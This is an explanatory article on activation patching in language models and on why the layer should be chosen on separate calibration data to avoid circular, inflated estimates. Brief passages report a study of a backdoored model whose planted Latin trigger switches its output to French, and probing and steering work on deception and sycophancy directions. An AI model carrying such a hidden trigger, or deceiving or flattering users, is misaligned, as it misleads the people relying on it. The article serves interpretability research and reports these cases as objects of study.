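# Choosing the Layer for a Causal Test on Separate Calibration Data

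## Patching a layer and choosing which layer to test

Some experiments try to find which of a language model's several dozen layers holds or uses a piece of information, such as the city in which a landmark stands. A researcher alters the model's internal state at one layer, measures how the output changes, repeats this at every layer, and reports the layer with the largest effect. As a safeguard, the researcher can choose the layer using one set of prompts, the calibration data, and measure its effect using another.

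The experiments belong to mechanistic interpretability, which studies a trained network's internal states to work out how it produces its outputs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes localisation as one of the field's basic goals, where localisation means identifying the components responsible for a particular function.

### Layers and the residual stream

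A transformer, the architecture of most current language models, first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through its layers in order. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in material from earlier token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

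r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here r(ℓ) is the vector that enters layer ℓ at a given position. Zhao (2026) gives an equation of this form in *From Approximation to Emergence* and calls it schematic because real models also rescale the vector.

This running vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The paper also says that information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively removes it. Information that layer 5 adds may therefore still be present at layer 25, which is one reason why the question of which layer holds it can have many correct answers.

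After the last layer, the unembedding step converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, which has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position. A ten-token prompt offers 320 combinations of layer and position at which to intervene, not counting the components inside each layer.

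### One patch, step by step

An activation is any internal value a model computes while processing a prompt. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run and measures the change in output. Zhang and Nanda illustrate it with a three-run experiment on two prompts that differ only in the landmark they name: "The Eiffel Tower is in", which calls for "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which calls for "Rome".

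1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the researcher records the logits.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and position the researcher overwrites the residual stream with the stored vector from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual from this mixed state.

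If the patched run leans towards "Paris", the transplanted vector carried something that separates the two prompts. The word "corrupted" only marks which run receives the patch; the prompt itself is normal. Some studies do damage the input. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Kevin Meng and colleagues, was an influential early use of the method and added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens.

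What a patch can detect depends on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a patch from "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark, whereas a patch from the Italian version of the Colosseum sentence traces the language of the prompt. The patch doesn't measure what the two prompts share, which in the Louvre example includes being an English sentence about a place.

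To put a number on the result, let m be the logit difference between the two answers, logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"). Recovery is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that the patch restores:

R = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

Suppose the clean run gives "Paris" a logit of 17 and "Rome" 13, so m_clean = 4. The corrupted run gives 12 and 15, so m_corrupted = −3. The patched run gives 15.6 and 13, so m_patched = 2.6. Then R = (2.6 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 5.6 / 7 = 0.8, which means the patch closed 80 per cent of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. R is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it closes the gap completely.

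The logit difference is useful because an effect that raises both cities' logits equally cancels out. But Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can lower the wrong answer's logit merely by damaging the model, and so look like a partial success. In the example, a patch that left "Paris" at 12 and lowered "Rome" from 15 to 12 would score R = 3/7, or about 0.43, even though "Paris" got no stronger. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

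R can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and researchers interpret this differently. Zhao treats such values as a sign that the patched state interacts nonlinearly with the rest of the computation. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) holds that recovery cannot legitimately exceed 1, and treats a profile with such values on one model, StableLM, as evidence of a faulty patch. Zhao is right about the arithmetic, because the formula does not cap R at 1. Still, a large overshoot at the first layer is a good reason to check the code. R is also unstable when the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is small, because dividing by a number near zero turns slight fluctuations in m into huge values of R.

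### The layer sweep

Each patch tests one layer, so a layer sweep repeats the patch at every layer in turn. A 32-layer model gives 32 values of R for each pair of prompts, and 100 pairs require 3,200 patched runs at a single token position. The researcher averages R over the pairs and plots the 32 average recoveries against depth.

The shape of the curve depends heavily on the position. At the landmark's own token, early patches tend to work well because later layers can still pass the new landmark on to the end of the sentence, while late patches come after that transfer. At the final position, late patches tend to work better than early ones, and success at the last layer is automatic. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a recovery of exactly 1.000 for a patch there and explains that no computation follows that could undo it.

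A patch to the residual stream is also cumulative. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a component patched at layer N has already received clean versions of everything before it. High recovery at layer 20 may therefore reflect computation in layer 4.

Kulumba and colleagues ran a layer sweep on Gaperon, a model whose developers had planted a trigger during training. After nine Latin tokens, its English output turns into French. The researchers replaced the vectors of those tokens with noise, then restored the clean residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. Recovery followed an S-shaped curve, steepest around layers 4 and 5, from which they inferred that layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger into the last position. The climb is the informative part of such a curve. The highest point means little, because recovery is so similar across the plateau that small fluctuations determine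 which layer has the highest recovery.

In other sweeps, recovery rises to a peak and then falls. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) reports this pattern over the 48 layers of Qwen2.5-14B, using 84 pairs of maths word problems with and without typing errors. Recovery was highest at layer 23 (82.1 per cent) and lowest at layer 47 (26.2 per cent).

When the plot shows a hump, the usual next step is to name its peak as the place where something happens. This is a localisation claim, a statement that a given layer or range of layers carries or uses a given piece of information. Venkatesh (2026) makes such a claim explicitly in *Negative Before Positive*. He paired 100 good-news prompts and 100 bad-news prompts with neutral versions, swept the layers of three small models, and recorded the layer with the largest effect for each pair. The effect peaked at 53 to 66 per cent of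 the models' depth for good news and at 14 to 27 per cent for bad news. He concluded that the models process the two at different depths and that emotional valence is "localized".

Tables can also obscure the choice of a peak layer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) lists patching recovery for many tasks and models, each as the maximum across layers on 50 test examples. (Recovery there means the fraction of patched outputs that match the correct answer, not R.) The table shows one number per task, so readers have to remember that it is the best of several dozen. Not every sweep identifies a layer. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, no layer or band stood out in the single-layer sweep, so the paper makes no localisation claim from it.

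Probing, steering and ablation also involve choosing a layer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations, and researchers often train one per layer and report the most accurate. Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream at some layer to push the output in a desired direction. Ablation removes an activation, for instance by setting it to zero, to test whether a behaviour persists without it.

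### Exploring and confirming

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two modes of patching. In exploratory patching, the researcher patches components one at a time, often in a sweep, to get an idea of which parts of the model take part in a task. In confirmatory patching, the researcher tests a hypothesis they have already stated. Heimersheim and Nanda usually take this hypothesis to be a circuit, a set of components that together produce a behaviour, and the researcher patches many components at once to check that the circuit is complete.

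They recommend narrow variations in prompts for exploration, because these show what each component is tracking, and a wide range of prompts for confirmation, varying everything the hypothesis mentions. This advice concerns the kind of prompt, so a researcher could follow it and still confirm on prompts already used in the search. That would be a serious gap for a claim about one layer. The hypothesis "Layer 14 restores at least half of the difference" can fail only if the researcher wrote it down before seeing layer 14's results on the prompts that test it.

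A single study can combine the modes. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), which concerns the written reasoning of language models, first scans tokens and layers in 33 cases of interest and 33 matched controls. It then patches the most promising sites together. In a further, held-out test, it picks sites on part of the cases and scores them on the rest, to check whether the effect holds beyond the cases used to find it. For choosing a layer, only the held-out test counts as confirmatory.

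### Three claims a paper may make

A sweep can support claims of very different strength, and papers often move between them within a paragraph. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) makes three such claims in a short passage. The experiment patched activations into a base model from a version of it trained to resist suggested wrong answers.

The most modest claim is that patching one activation at residual layer 26 recovered 78 per cent of the trained model's gain in accuracy, on prompts where the trained model succeeded and the base model gave the suggested answer. To believe this, a reader needs a fair estimate of the size of this effect and its margin of error.

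A comparison claim is a claim that one layer differs from others. The same passage makes one when it reports that layers 22 to 32 dominate recovery while early layers contribute little. Such a claim needs evidence about the differences between layers. If layer 14 recovers 0.62 and layer 15 recovers 0.60, both effects may be reliable while their ranking is due to chance, and only the pair-by-pair differences between the two layers can test the ranking.

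The localisation claim goes furthest beyond what was measured. From the single patch at layer 26, the paper infers that the mechanism is "concentrated enough" for one targeted intervention to reproduce most of the behaviour. That wording stays fairly close to the effect. By contrast, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Peter Hase and colleagues, makes the inference part of the measurement by describing the effect at a layer as an estimate of how much information the representations restored there contain. Because information persists in the residual stream, a layer can have a large effect, even one reliably larger than its neighbours', without being the only place that holds the information or the place where the model computed it. Testing more prompts makes the size of the effect and the difference between layers more certain, but does not show whether the information is also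 held elsewhere or where it was computed.

### The calibration split and the test split

The highest score among 32 layers is usually due partly to chance, so the chosen layer's score tends to be too high on the prompts used to choose it. To address this, a researcher first divides the prompts into a calibration split and a test split. The researcher uses the calibration split only to choose the layer and other settings, then fixes every choice and measures the causal outcome on the test split.

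"Other settings" include the token position, the metric and how the prompt is corrupted. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak around layer 16 when they corrupted prompts with noise, but hardly any peak when they swapped in another subject. If researchers try both methods and keep the one with the sharper curve, that choice belongs on the calibration split.

The "calibration" in "calibration split" means adjusting an instrument before taking a reading. It does not refer to the word's other meaning in machine learning, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Other interpretability work also uses the word in the instrument sense. For example, *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) sets aside 1,000 maths problems as calibration data for measuring activations and uses separate problems for evaluation.

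Some papers use the terms training and validation data instead. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) divides each of two families of 30 prompt pairs into 18 for training, 6 for validation and 6 for testing. Each pair appears in four versions, which combine two prompt styles with two answer orders. All four versions stay in the same split, so near-copies of an item don't end up in different splits. The paper's main plot of recovery by layer uses the six validation pairs in each family, which are very few for distinguishing one layer from the next.

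## How choosing and testing on the same prompts biases the result

Suppose a researcher tests 32 layers on the same 50 pairs of prompts, finds the highest average recovery at layer 14, and reports that average as the layer's effect. The researcher has used the same data both to choose the layer and to measure its effect, which is called circular analysis or double dipping. The reported effect tends to be too large, and layer 14 may have had the highest average only because of the prompts that happened to be in the sample.

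### Double dipping in brain imaging

Neuroscientists argued about this problem at length in 2009. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of the brain called voxels, and a single image contains tens or hundreds of thousands of them. In a typical study, researchers search for voxels that respond to something, such as faces, and then report how strongly those voxels respond. This search is like a layer sweep, with voxels in place of layers.

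*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) defines double dipping as using the same data to select something and to analyse what was selected. The paper argues that this distorts the results whenever the reported statistic depends on the selection criterion under the null hypothesis, which is the assumption that the effect does not exist. Reusing data is therefore not an error if the statistic and the criterion are independent under that assumption.

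One of their demonstrations used real brain scans of people viewing pictures of objects. In some runs the participants judged whether the object was animate, and in others whether it was pleasant. The researchers tried to work out from brain activity which category of object a person saw and which question the person was answering. They selected promising voxels using all the data, and only then divided the data into a training half and a test half. Accuracy exceeded 90 per cent for both the category and the question, but the same procedure gave equivalent accuracy on random numbers. When the researchers selected voxels without using the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the question also fell to chance, while accuracy for the category fell to about 75 per cent and stayed significant. The circular analysis had made a spurious finding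 look as good as a real but overstated one, because splitting the data after selecting the voxels did not prevent the bias.

A second demonstration simulated a brain region that responds equally to conditions A and B and does not respond to condition D. The researchers located the region by comparing A with D, and corrected properly for the number of voxels. They found the right region, but when they compared A with B in the same data, the response to A was significantly stronger at the 5 per cent level in 20 of 100 simulations. Voxels were more likely to be included in the region if noise had raised their response to A, so the region's average for A was too high.

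Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42 per cent), and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since a distortion can be small or affect only a side result.

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed that many studies reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and a personality measure. These looked too high, because unreliable measures limit how high an observed correlation can be. If the personality scale has a reliability of 0.8 and the brain measure 0.7, even a perfect underlying relationship should give an observed correlation of only √(0.8 × 0.7), or just under 0.75. Vul and colleagues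 asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had computed their correlations, and got answers for 53. In 28 cases, the researchers had selected voxels because they correlated with the personality measure, then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Most of the largest correlations came from these analyses.

To show how large this bias can be, Vul and colleagues compared temperatures on Adak Island in Alaska with 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. They kept the stocks with the strongest correlations and obtained an average correlation of −0.87, which is not evidence that the island's temperature predicts stock prices.

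The replies disagreed about what had gone wrong. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) argued that testing every voxel in a single step is a valid way to find regions with reliable correlations. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, called Vul et al.'s argument overstated and said it came down to two familiar points, including the need to account for multiple tests. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but blamed the combination of small samples and strict significance thresholds.

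These positions are more compatible than they sound. A search can correctly detect an effect and still overstate its size, and chance affects selection more when the sample is small. A year later, five researchers with differing views, including Kriegeskorte, Lindquist, Nichols and Vul, published a joint set of answers in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (2010). They agree that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size, and they judge slight distortions to be common in neuroscience and severe errors less so.

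### Multiple testing, overfitting and exploration

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) lists circular analysis and failure to correct for multiple comparisons as separate mistakes. They often occur together in a layer sweep but have different consequences.

Testing many layers without correction produces false positives. If no layer has any effect and a researcher runs 32 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the probability that at least one layer passes is 1 − 0.95³², or about 0.81. A stricter threshold solves this. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides 5 per cent by 32, so each layer must pass at about 0.16 per cent. But the correction does not change the estimated effect. As Yarkoni pointed out, a stricter threshold can even increase the overestimate among layers that pass, because a small true effect must be overestimated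 by more to pass.

A model overfits through its adjustable weights. A linear probe on Gaperon's residual stream has 4,096 of them, so it can perfectly separate 100 prompts under any labeling, barring coincidences such as identical activations. Kriegeskorte and colleagues make the same point with 100 voxels and 100 brain patterns. Researchers usually address this by scoring the probe on prompts it was not trained on. This gives a fair accuracy for each layer's probe, but reporting only the highest of the 32 accuracies reintroduces selection bias. Although patching has no weights to fit, the choice among 32 layers can still depend on noise. Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe selection as a special case of weighting, in which every weight is 0 or 1.

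Exploration, such as the sweeps that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, is legitimate when a paper labels it as exploration. For example, "Recovery was highest at layer 14 in this sample, and we have not tested it on other prompts" is an honest report of a sweep. Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues say that data exploration should not be discouraged, but they object to presenting the outcome as a confirmed finding.

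### Why the best score is too high

*Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* (2009) calls the problem a type of selection bias that is neither new nor unique to fMRI. The same argument applies to a layer sweep.

1. Each layer ℓ has a true effect μ(ℓ). This is the average recovery over all the prompts that the claim is meant to cover.
2. A researcher measures the effect on a sample of prompts and gets m(ℓ) = μ(ℓ) + e(ℓ), where e(ℓ) is the sampling error. For a layer named in advance, the error averages zero over repeated samples.
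3. The researcher chooses the layer with the largest measured effect. Call it ℓ*. A layer can reach the top through a large true effect, a lucky error or both.
4. On average, therefore, the chosen layer's error is positive or at best zero.

Written as an inequality, with E for the average over repeated samples:

E[max m(ℓ)] ≥ max μ(ℓ) ≥ E[μ(ℓ*)]

The left-hand part holds because the largest measured effect is never smaller than the measured effect of the layer with the largest true effect, and that layer's measured effect equals its true effect on average. The right-hand part holds because the chosen layer's true effect cannot exceed the largest true effect.

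The first part of the inequality holds because the top score overstates what even the best layer can do, and the second because the chosen layer may not be the best one. The selection bias is the leftmost term minus the rightmost, which is the average amount by which the reported effect exceeds the chosen layer's true effect.

### A worked example

Take 32 layers with equal true effects, so that any difference between them in the sweep is luck. Suppose recovery varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the researcher uses 50 pairs. The standard error of each layer's average is then 0.4/√50 = 0.057. If the errors are independent between layers and follow a normal distribution, the largest of 32 errors is on average about 2.07 standard errors above zero. The bias is

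2.07 × 0.057 ≈ 0.12

If the true recovery is 0.30 at every layer, the researcher will on average report about 0.42 for the layer with the highest measured recovery. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval contains the true effect in 95 per cent of experiments for a layer chosen in advance, but in only about 44 per cent for the top layer in this example.

If the true effect is zero at every layer, the top layer still scores 0.12 on average, or 2.07 standard errors, which many readers would accept as significant. Makin, Tyson-Carr and colleagues (2022) warn in *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* that an effect right at the 5 per cent threshold has only a 50 per cent chance of passing again in a repeat of the experiment. That figure assumes the true effect equals the measured one. Here the true effect is zero, so the same layer would pass on new prompts only 5 per cent of the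 time.

Using more prompts reduces the bias. With 500 pairs, the standard error falls to 0.018 and the bias to about 0.04. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. Searching 320 combinations of layer and position, as in Gaperon's ten-token prompt, raises the multiplier from 2.07 to about 2.9 and the bias with 50 pairs from 0.12 to 0.16. Even 100,000 independent voxels in a brain scan would give a multiplier of only about 4.4. A layer sweep has far fewer candidates than a brain scan, but its bias can still be substantial when the set of prompts is small.

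The bias is largest when all layers have the same true effect. The table below still assumes 50 pairs and independent errors, but one layer has a larger true effect than the other 31, which remain equal.

| True lead of the best layer | How often the researcher chooses it | Average overstatement of the chosen layer's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no single best layer | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 91% | 0.02 |
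| 0.4 | over 99.9% | below 0.001 |

When the lead is 0.4, or about seven standard errors, the bias nearly disappears because the same layer wins in almost every sample. A lead of 0.1 would look sizable on a plot, but the researcher would choose the wrong layer more often than the right one.

The bias can also create a false difference between two kinds of prompt. Vul and colleagues give an example from a study of jealousy. In one brain area, activity correlated with self-reported jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, and in another area the pattern was reversed. But the researchers had picked the first area because of its correlation in men and the second because of its correlation in women, so only the high figure in each area was circular. The same can happen if a researcher picks the best layer for French prompts and then compares French with German at that layer. In the worked example,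 the French score is too high by 0.12 on average. If the German prompts are a separate sample, their score has no such bias, so the model appears to treat the languages differently even if it doesn't.

### When layers share their luck

Assuming that errors are independent across layers is pessimistic, because every layer processes the same prompts and neighbouring layers have similar residual streams. A prompt pair that gives high recovery at layer 14 will usually give high recovery at layer 15 too.

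Suppose the errors of any two layers have a correlation of 0.9. Each error then consists of a part that all layers share and a part specific to the layer. The shared part raises or lowers the whole curve and has no influence on which layer comes first. Only the specific part affects the ranking, and it accounts for a tenth of the variance. Its standard deviation is therefore √0.1, or 0.32, times the full standard error, and the bias shrinks in proportion:

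0.12 × 0.32 ≈ 0.04

Ten times as many prompts would bring the same reduction. Correlation also makes it easier to rank the layers. The standard error of the difference between two layers is 0.08 with independent errors and 0.025 with a correlation of 0.9. With that correlation, a researcher would pick a layer with a true lead of 0.1 more than 99 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent in the table.

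In practice, the chance errors in recovery may be almost perfectly correlated between layers 14 and 15 but almost uncorrelated between layers 3 and 28. If all the correlations are between 0 and 0.9, the bias in the example is between 0.12 and 0.04. A researcher who has saved the recovery of every pair at every layer can compute the correlations directly. Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe a similar effect in brain images, where smoothing the data, or requiring the selected voxels to form one connected region, reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

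Shared luck still affects the result. In the example, each layer's recovery has a standard error of 0.057, because a sample of easy prompts raises every layer's score. A confidence interval accounts for this ordinary uncertainty.

### When the choice does no harm

Choosing a layer does not bias the reported effect if the errors in the scores used to choose it are independent of the errors in the outcome. The outcome error at the chosen layer is then ordinary sampling error, as likely to raise the reported effect as to lower it. The layer may still be a poor choice, but the reported effect is a fair estimate for it.

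A layer taken from an earlier paper that used other prompts meets this condition. So does a layer chosen by a rule that ignores the data, such as "the middle layer", just as a brain region defined only by anatomy does in fMRI. A layer chosen on a separate random sample of prompts also meets it, even if the researcher uses the same patching score for the choice and the test. The errors in the two samples must be independent, but the true effects should be the same, because otherwise the choice would be useless.

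Choosing by one score and testing another can still bias the result. Kriegeskorte and colleagues discuss an experiment with conditions A and B in which the researcher selects voxels by the sum of the two responses and then tests the difference between them. If the two conditions have equal amounts of independent data, selecting by the sum does not bias the difference. But if A has more data than B, the average for B is noisier. Voxels with a high sum will then tend to be those where noise raised the average for B, which makes the difference A − B too low.

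Choosing the layer by probe accuracy can inflate the recovery measured by patching, even if the researcher chooses before seeing any patching results. Suppose the researcher trains probes to identify the landmark's city, finds the highest accuracy at layer 14, and patches only that layer, using the same 50 pairs. Accuracy and recovery both depend on which landmarks are in the sample. If the sample contains many landmarks whose city the model represents unusually clearly at layer 14, the probe will do well there, and the patch may well restore more there too.

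The size of this bias depends on the correlation r between the two scores' errors at the same layer. In the worked example, if all layers are also equally good for probing, the bias is r times the 0.12 it would be if the researcher chose by recovery. With r = 0.3, the bias is just under 0.04. With r = 0 there is no bias, and with a negative r the reported effect is too low.

Patching on other prompts is simpler than trying to show that r is near zero by comparing probe scores and recoveries pair by pair. At a single layer, 50 pairs determine a correlation only to within about ±0.28, so a researcher could easily miss an r of 0.25.

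*Alpha/beta power decreases track the fidelity of stimulus-specific information* defends a similar choice in brain imaging. The study selected regions where the fMRI signal carried information about the particular stimulus, then tested whether the amount of information in those regions was related to the strength of certain brain rhythms. According to the paper, this would be circular only if the rhythms also carried information about the stimulus, and a Bayesian test gave moderate evidence that they did not. Moderate evidence against one kind of link is weaker than the strict independence that Kriegeskorte and colleagues ask researchers to demonstrate.

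### The objection that the model is deterministic

A layer can do well in a sweep by chance because recovery varies across prompt pairs. Repeating a patch on the same pair gives the same recovery, since a language model computes the same activations each time it processes the same prompt, apart from tiny rounding differences. Brain scans, by contrast, differ from one minute to the next even in the same person.

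But the standard deviation of 0.4 in the worked example does not describe measurement noise. It describes how much recovery differs between pairs. A patch might restore 0.9 of the difference for the Colosseum and 0.1 for a little-known monument. Fifty other landmarks would give a different average at every layer, and perhaps a different winner. The prompts are a sample, and the sampling error comes from the choice of prompts. (Some methods do add measurement noise as well. When Meng and colleagues corrupted prompts with random noise, the result for a single prompt depended on the random draw.)

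Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues point out that new scans of the same people can support a claim about those people, but a claim about people in general requires scans of other people. In patching, prompts take the place of people. Running the same prompts again adds no new evidence, and a claim about prompts in general has to be tested on other prompts. Zhao likewise counts transfer to held-out examples as part of strong evidence for a circuit.

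The objection does hold when the claim is only about the prompts tested. Suppose a researcher patches a fixed sentence about the capital of each of the 50 US states and claims only that, for these 50 sentences, recovery is highest at layer 14. The 50 sentences are then the whole population, so the averages are exact and there is no selection bias. This no longer applies if the researcher claims that the model "recalls capitals at layer 14", because that claim also covers other countries and other wordings.

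*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the statistical view by arguing that explanations of a network are estimates and should come with stated uncertainty. Its title refers to an experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon in a scanner pictures of people in social situations and found apparent brain responses. Makin and Orban de Xivry report that the responses vanished after standard corrections for multiple comparisons. The paper also points out that probing, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Testing on fresh prompts would not necessarily expose that problem, since a random network may behave consistently on them too.

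### The objection that large effects need no correction

If patching layer 14 gives a recovery of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.057, the result is 14 standard errors above zero. Subtracting the full bias of 0.12 leaves 0.68, which is still 12 standard errors above zero, so no correction is needed to conclude that the patch has an effect. Nichols similarly notes in the 2010 discussion that the bias shrinks to zero as the true effect grows relative to its variability.

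That is right when a voxel has to pass a fixed threshold, because a voxel with a large enough effect will pass with or without luck. But when the top layer is picked, the bias depends on how far the best layer's true effect is above the others, not on the general level of the effects. If all 32 layers had a true recovery of 0.80, the bias would be 0.12, the same as if they all had a true recovery of zero.

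The identity of the best layer is even less reliable. Suppose layers 12 to 18 all have a true recovery of 0.80 and every other layer has a much lower one. The highest of the seven measured scores will average about 0.88, which overstates that layer's effect by a tenth. Each of the seven is equally likely to score highest, so a researcher who repeats the test on a second sample of 50 pairs will choose the same layer only one time in seven. The researcher could safely report strong recovery somewhere between layers 12 and 18, but would have no grounds for singling out layer 14.

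## Choosing the layer on a calibration split, step by step

A researcher who suspects that layer 14 ranked first by luck can measure its effect again on new prompts. The new measurement is fair if the researcher makes every choice before seeing any patching results on those prompts.

### The procedure

1. State the claim and the population of prompts it covers. For example: "In English sentences about well-known landmarks, patching the residual stream at the landmark's last token, at a single layer, restores at least half of the logit difference between the two cities."
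2. List the independent units, such as pairs of landmarks, and assign each unit at random to the calibration split or the test split.
3. Fix the candidate layers, the token position, the score that will rank the layers, and a rule for ties.
4. Run the sweep on the calibration split and apply the rule.
5. Write the chosen layer in a dated record, together with the exclusions, the controls, the pass mark and, for steering, the direction and its strength.
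6. Run the causal test once on the test split. Run the same intervention at randomly drawn layers, and again with random vectors of the same length as the real one.
7. Report every outcome that the record promised, including failures.

The candidates in step 3 should exclude layers where a patch succeeds automatically. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) patches a model's internal estimate of how expert its conversation partner is and measures the result with a probe at the last layer. The paper points out that a patch at that same layer should score near 1 whatever it contains, so a sweep that included the layer would probably choose it every time.

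Suppose the pass mark in step 5 requires the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for average recovery to lie above 0.50. If the test split has 150 pairs and recovery has a standard deviation of 0.4, as in the earlier example, the interval extends 0.064 on either side of the average. The measured average must then exceed 0.564, and the true average must be about 0.59 for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. A researcher who saw 0.62 on the calibration split should expect somewhat less on the test split, so this test could easily fail even if the claim is true.

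### Keeping copies of an item together

Suppose a data set contains 50 landmark pairs, each in four wordings, which makes 200 prompt pairs. If a researcher randomly puts 50 of these prompt pairs in the calibration split, about 58 per cent of the test items will have at least one rewording there. Chance effects specific to a landmark pair can then influence both the choice of layer and the test result. To prevent this, the researcher should keep all four wordings of a landmark pair in the same split. If the claim is about wordings in general, the two splits should also use different templates.

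The margin of error should also come from resampling whole units, because four wordings of one landmark pair carry less information than four landmark pairs. *Encoded Early, Used Late* resamples pairs this way 1,000 times.

The two splits can also share duplicates when they come from different batches. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied maths solutions in which a model writes a wrong plus or minus sign. They compared their two batches by problem number and by the entries of the matrices. For one model, Qwen-2.5-72B, they dropped 59 of 206 new cases because they matched earlier ones.

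*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes a related limit. It searched the 24-layer model Pythia-410m for influential attention heads using batches of 48 prompts, then evaluated the chosen heads on separate batches of 96. In some conditions the inputs were fixed, so prompts repeated. The paper notes that finding the same heads in five such runs does not test whether those heads are also influential on new prompts.

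### What to rank the layers by

Ranking layers by patching effect is the most direct option, because it measures the same thing on the calibration split as the test does. It also takes the most compute, with 1,600 patched runs for 50 pairs and 32 layers.

Probe accuracy takes less compute to measure, since the researcher can store the activations once and train a probe at every layer. But a layer where a probe detects a property well may be a poor place to change it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, therefore used different scores for the two purposes. They searched the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model, for directions that correspond to deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim.

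To choose a detection layer, they trained a simple probe at each layer and calculated its AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random example of the behaviour above a random counterexample. They used five-fold cross-validation on the training data and chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. To choose where to steer, they added each layer's direction while the model read training transcripts that lacked the behaviour, and measured how far this moved the model towards answering that the behaviour was present. They chose the five consecutive layers with the largest total effect.

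| Behaviour | Detection layer | Steering layers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High-stakes situations | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

For two of the three behaviours, a researcher who steered at the best detection layer would have intervened nine or ten layers after the best steering block. The tie rule was needed for deception, where AUROC was at least 0.996 from layer 11 to layer 20 and exactly 1.000 at both 12 and 13. The rule takes the earliest of the tied layers, so the detection layer was 12.

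Bajwa and Poesio chose layers using only training data, so the choice could not inflate the results on their evaluation sets, but it could still bias a comparison between methods. They chose all layers using directions computed as the difference between two class averages, then compared those directions with ones from logistic regression at the same layers. They acknowledge that this mildly favours the difference of averages. A fairer comparison would use the calibration data to choose a layer separately for each method.

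Earlier steering work used both kinds of score. According to Bajwa and Poesio, inference-time intervention (2023) used probe accuracy on validation data to choose attention heads. Contrastive activation addition (2024) used a test of every layer to choose the one with the largest effect on the model's answers.

A researcher can also choose layers without looking at any behaviour. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* did so from the weights alone. Singular value decomposition breaks a weight matrix into directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how strongly the matrix stretches inputs along it. The study selected a layer if it met two conditions:

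- an exponent fitted to the layer's largest singular values was below 2.5;
- the ratio of the squared singular values in the strongest 1 per cent of directions to those in an equal number of the weakest was above the model's median.

Before any behavioural run, the rule selected layers 16–24 in Llama-3.1-8B, 15–23 in Mistral-7B, 20–31 in Qwen2.5-14B and 13–21 in Phi-3-Mini. The researchers then deleted the strongest directions in those layers. Llama's average over five reasoning benchmarks fell from 57.9 to 35.1, but only to 54.8 when they made random changes with the same singular values. The deletion lowered scores more than the random changes did in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and 18 of the differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers kept all 39 selected layers, including 11 that failed a check of the theory behind the experiment.

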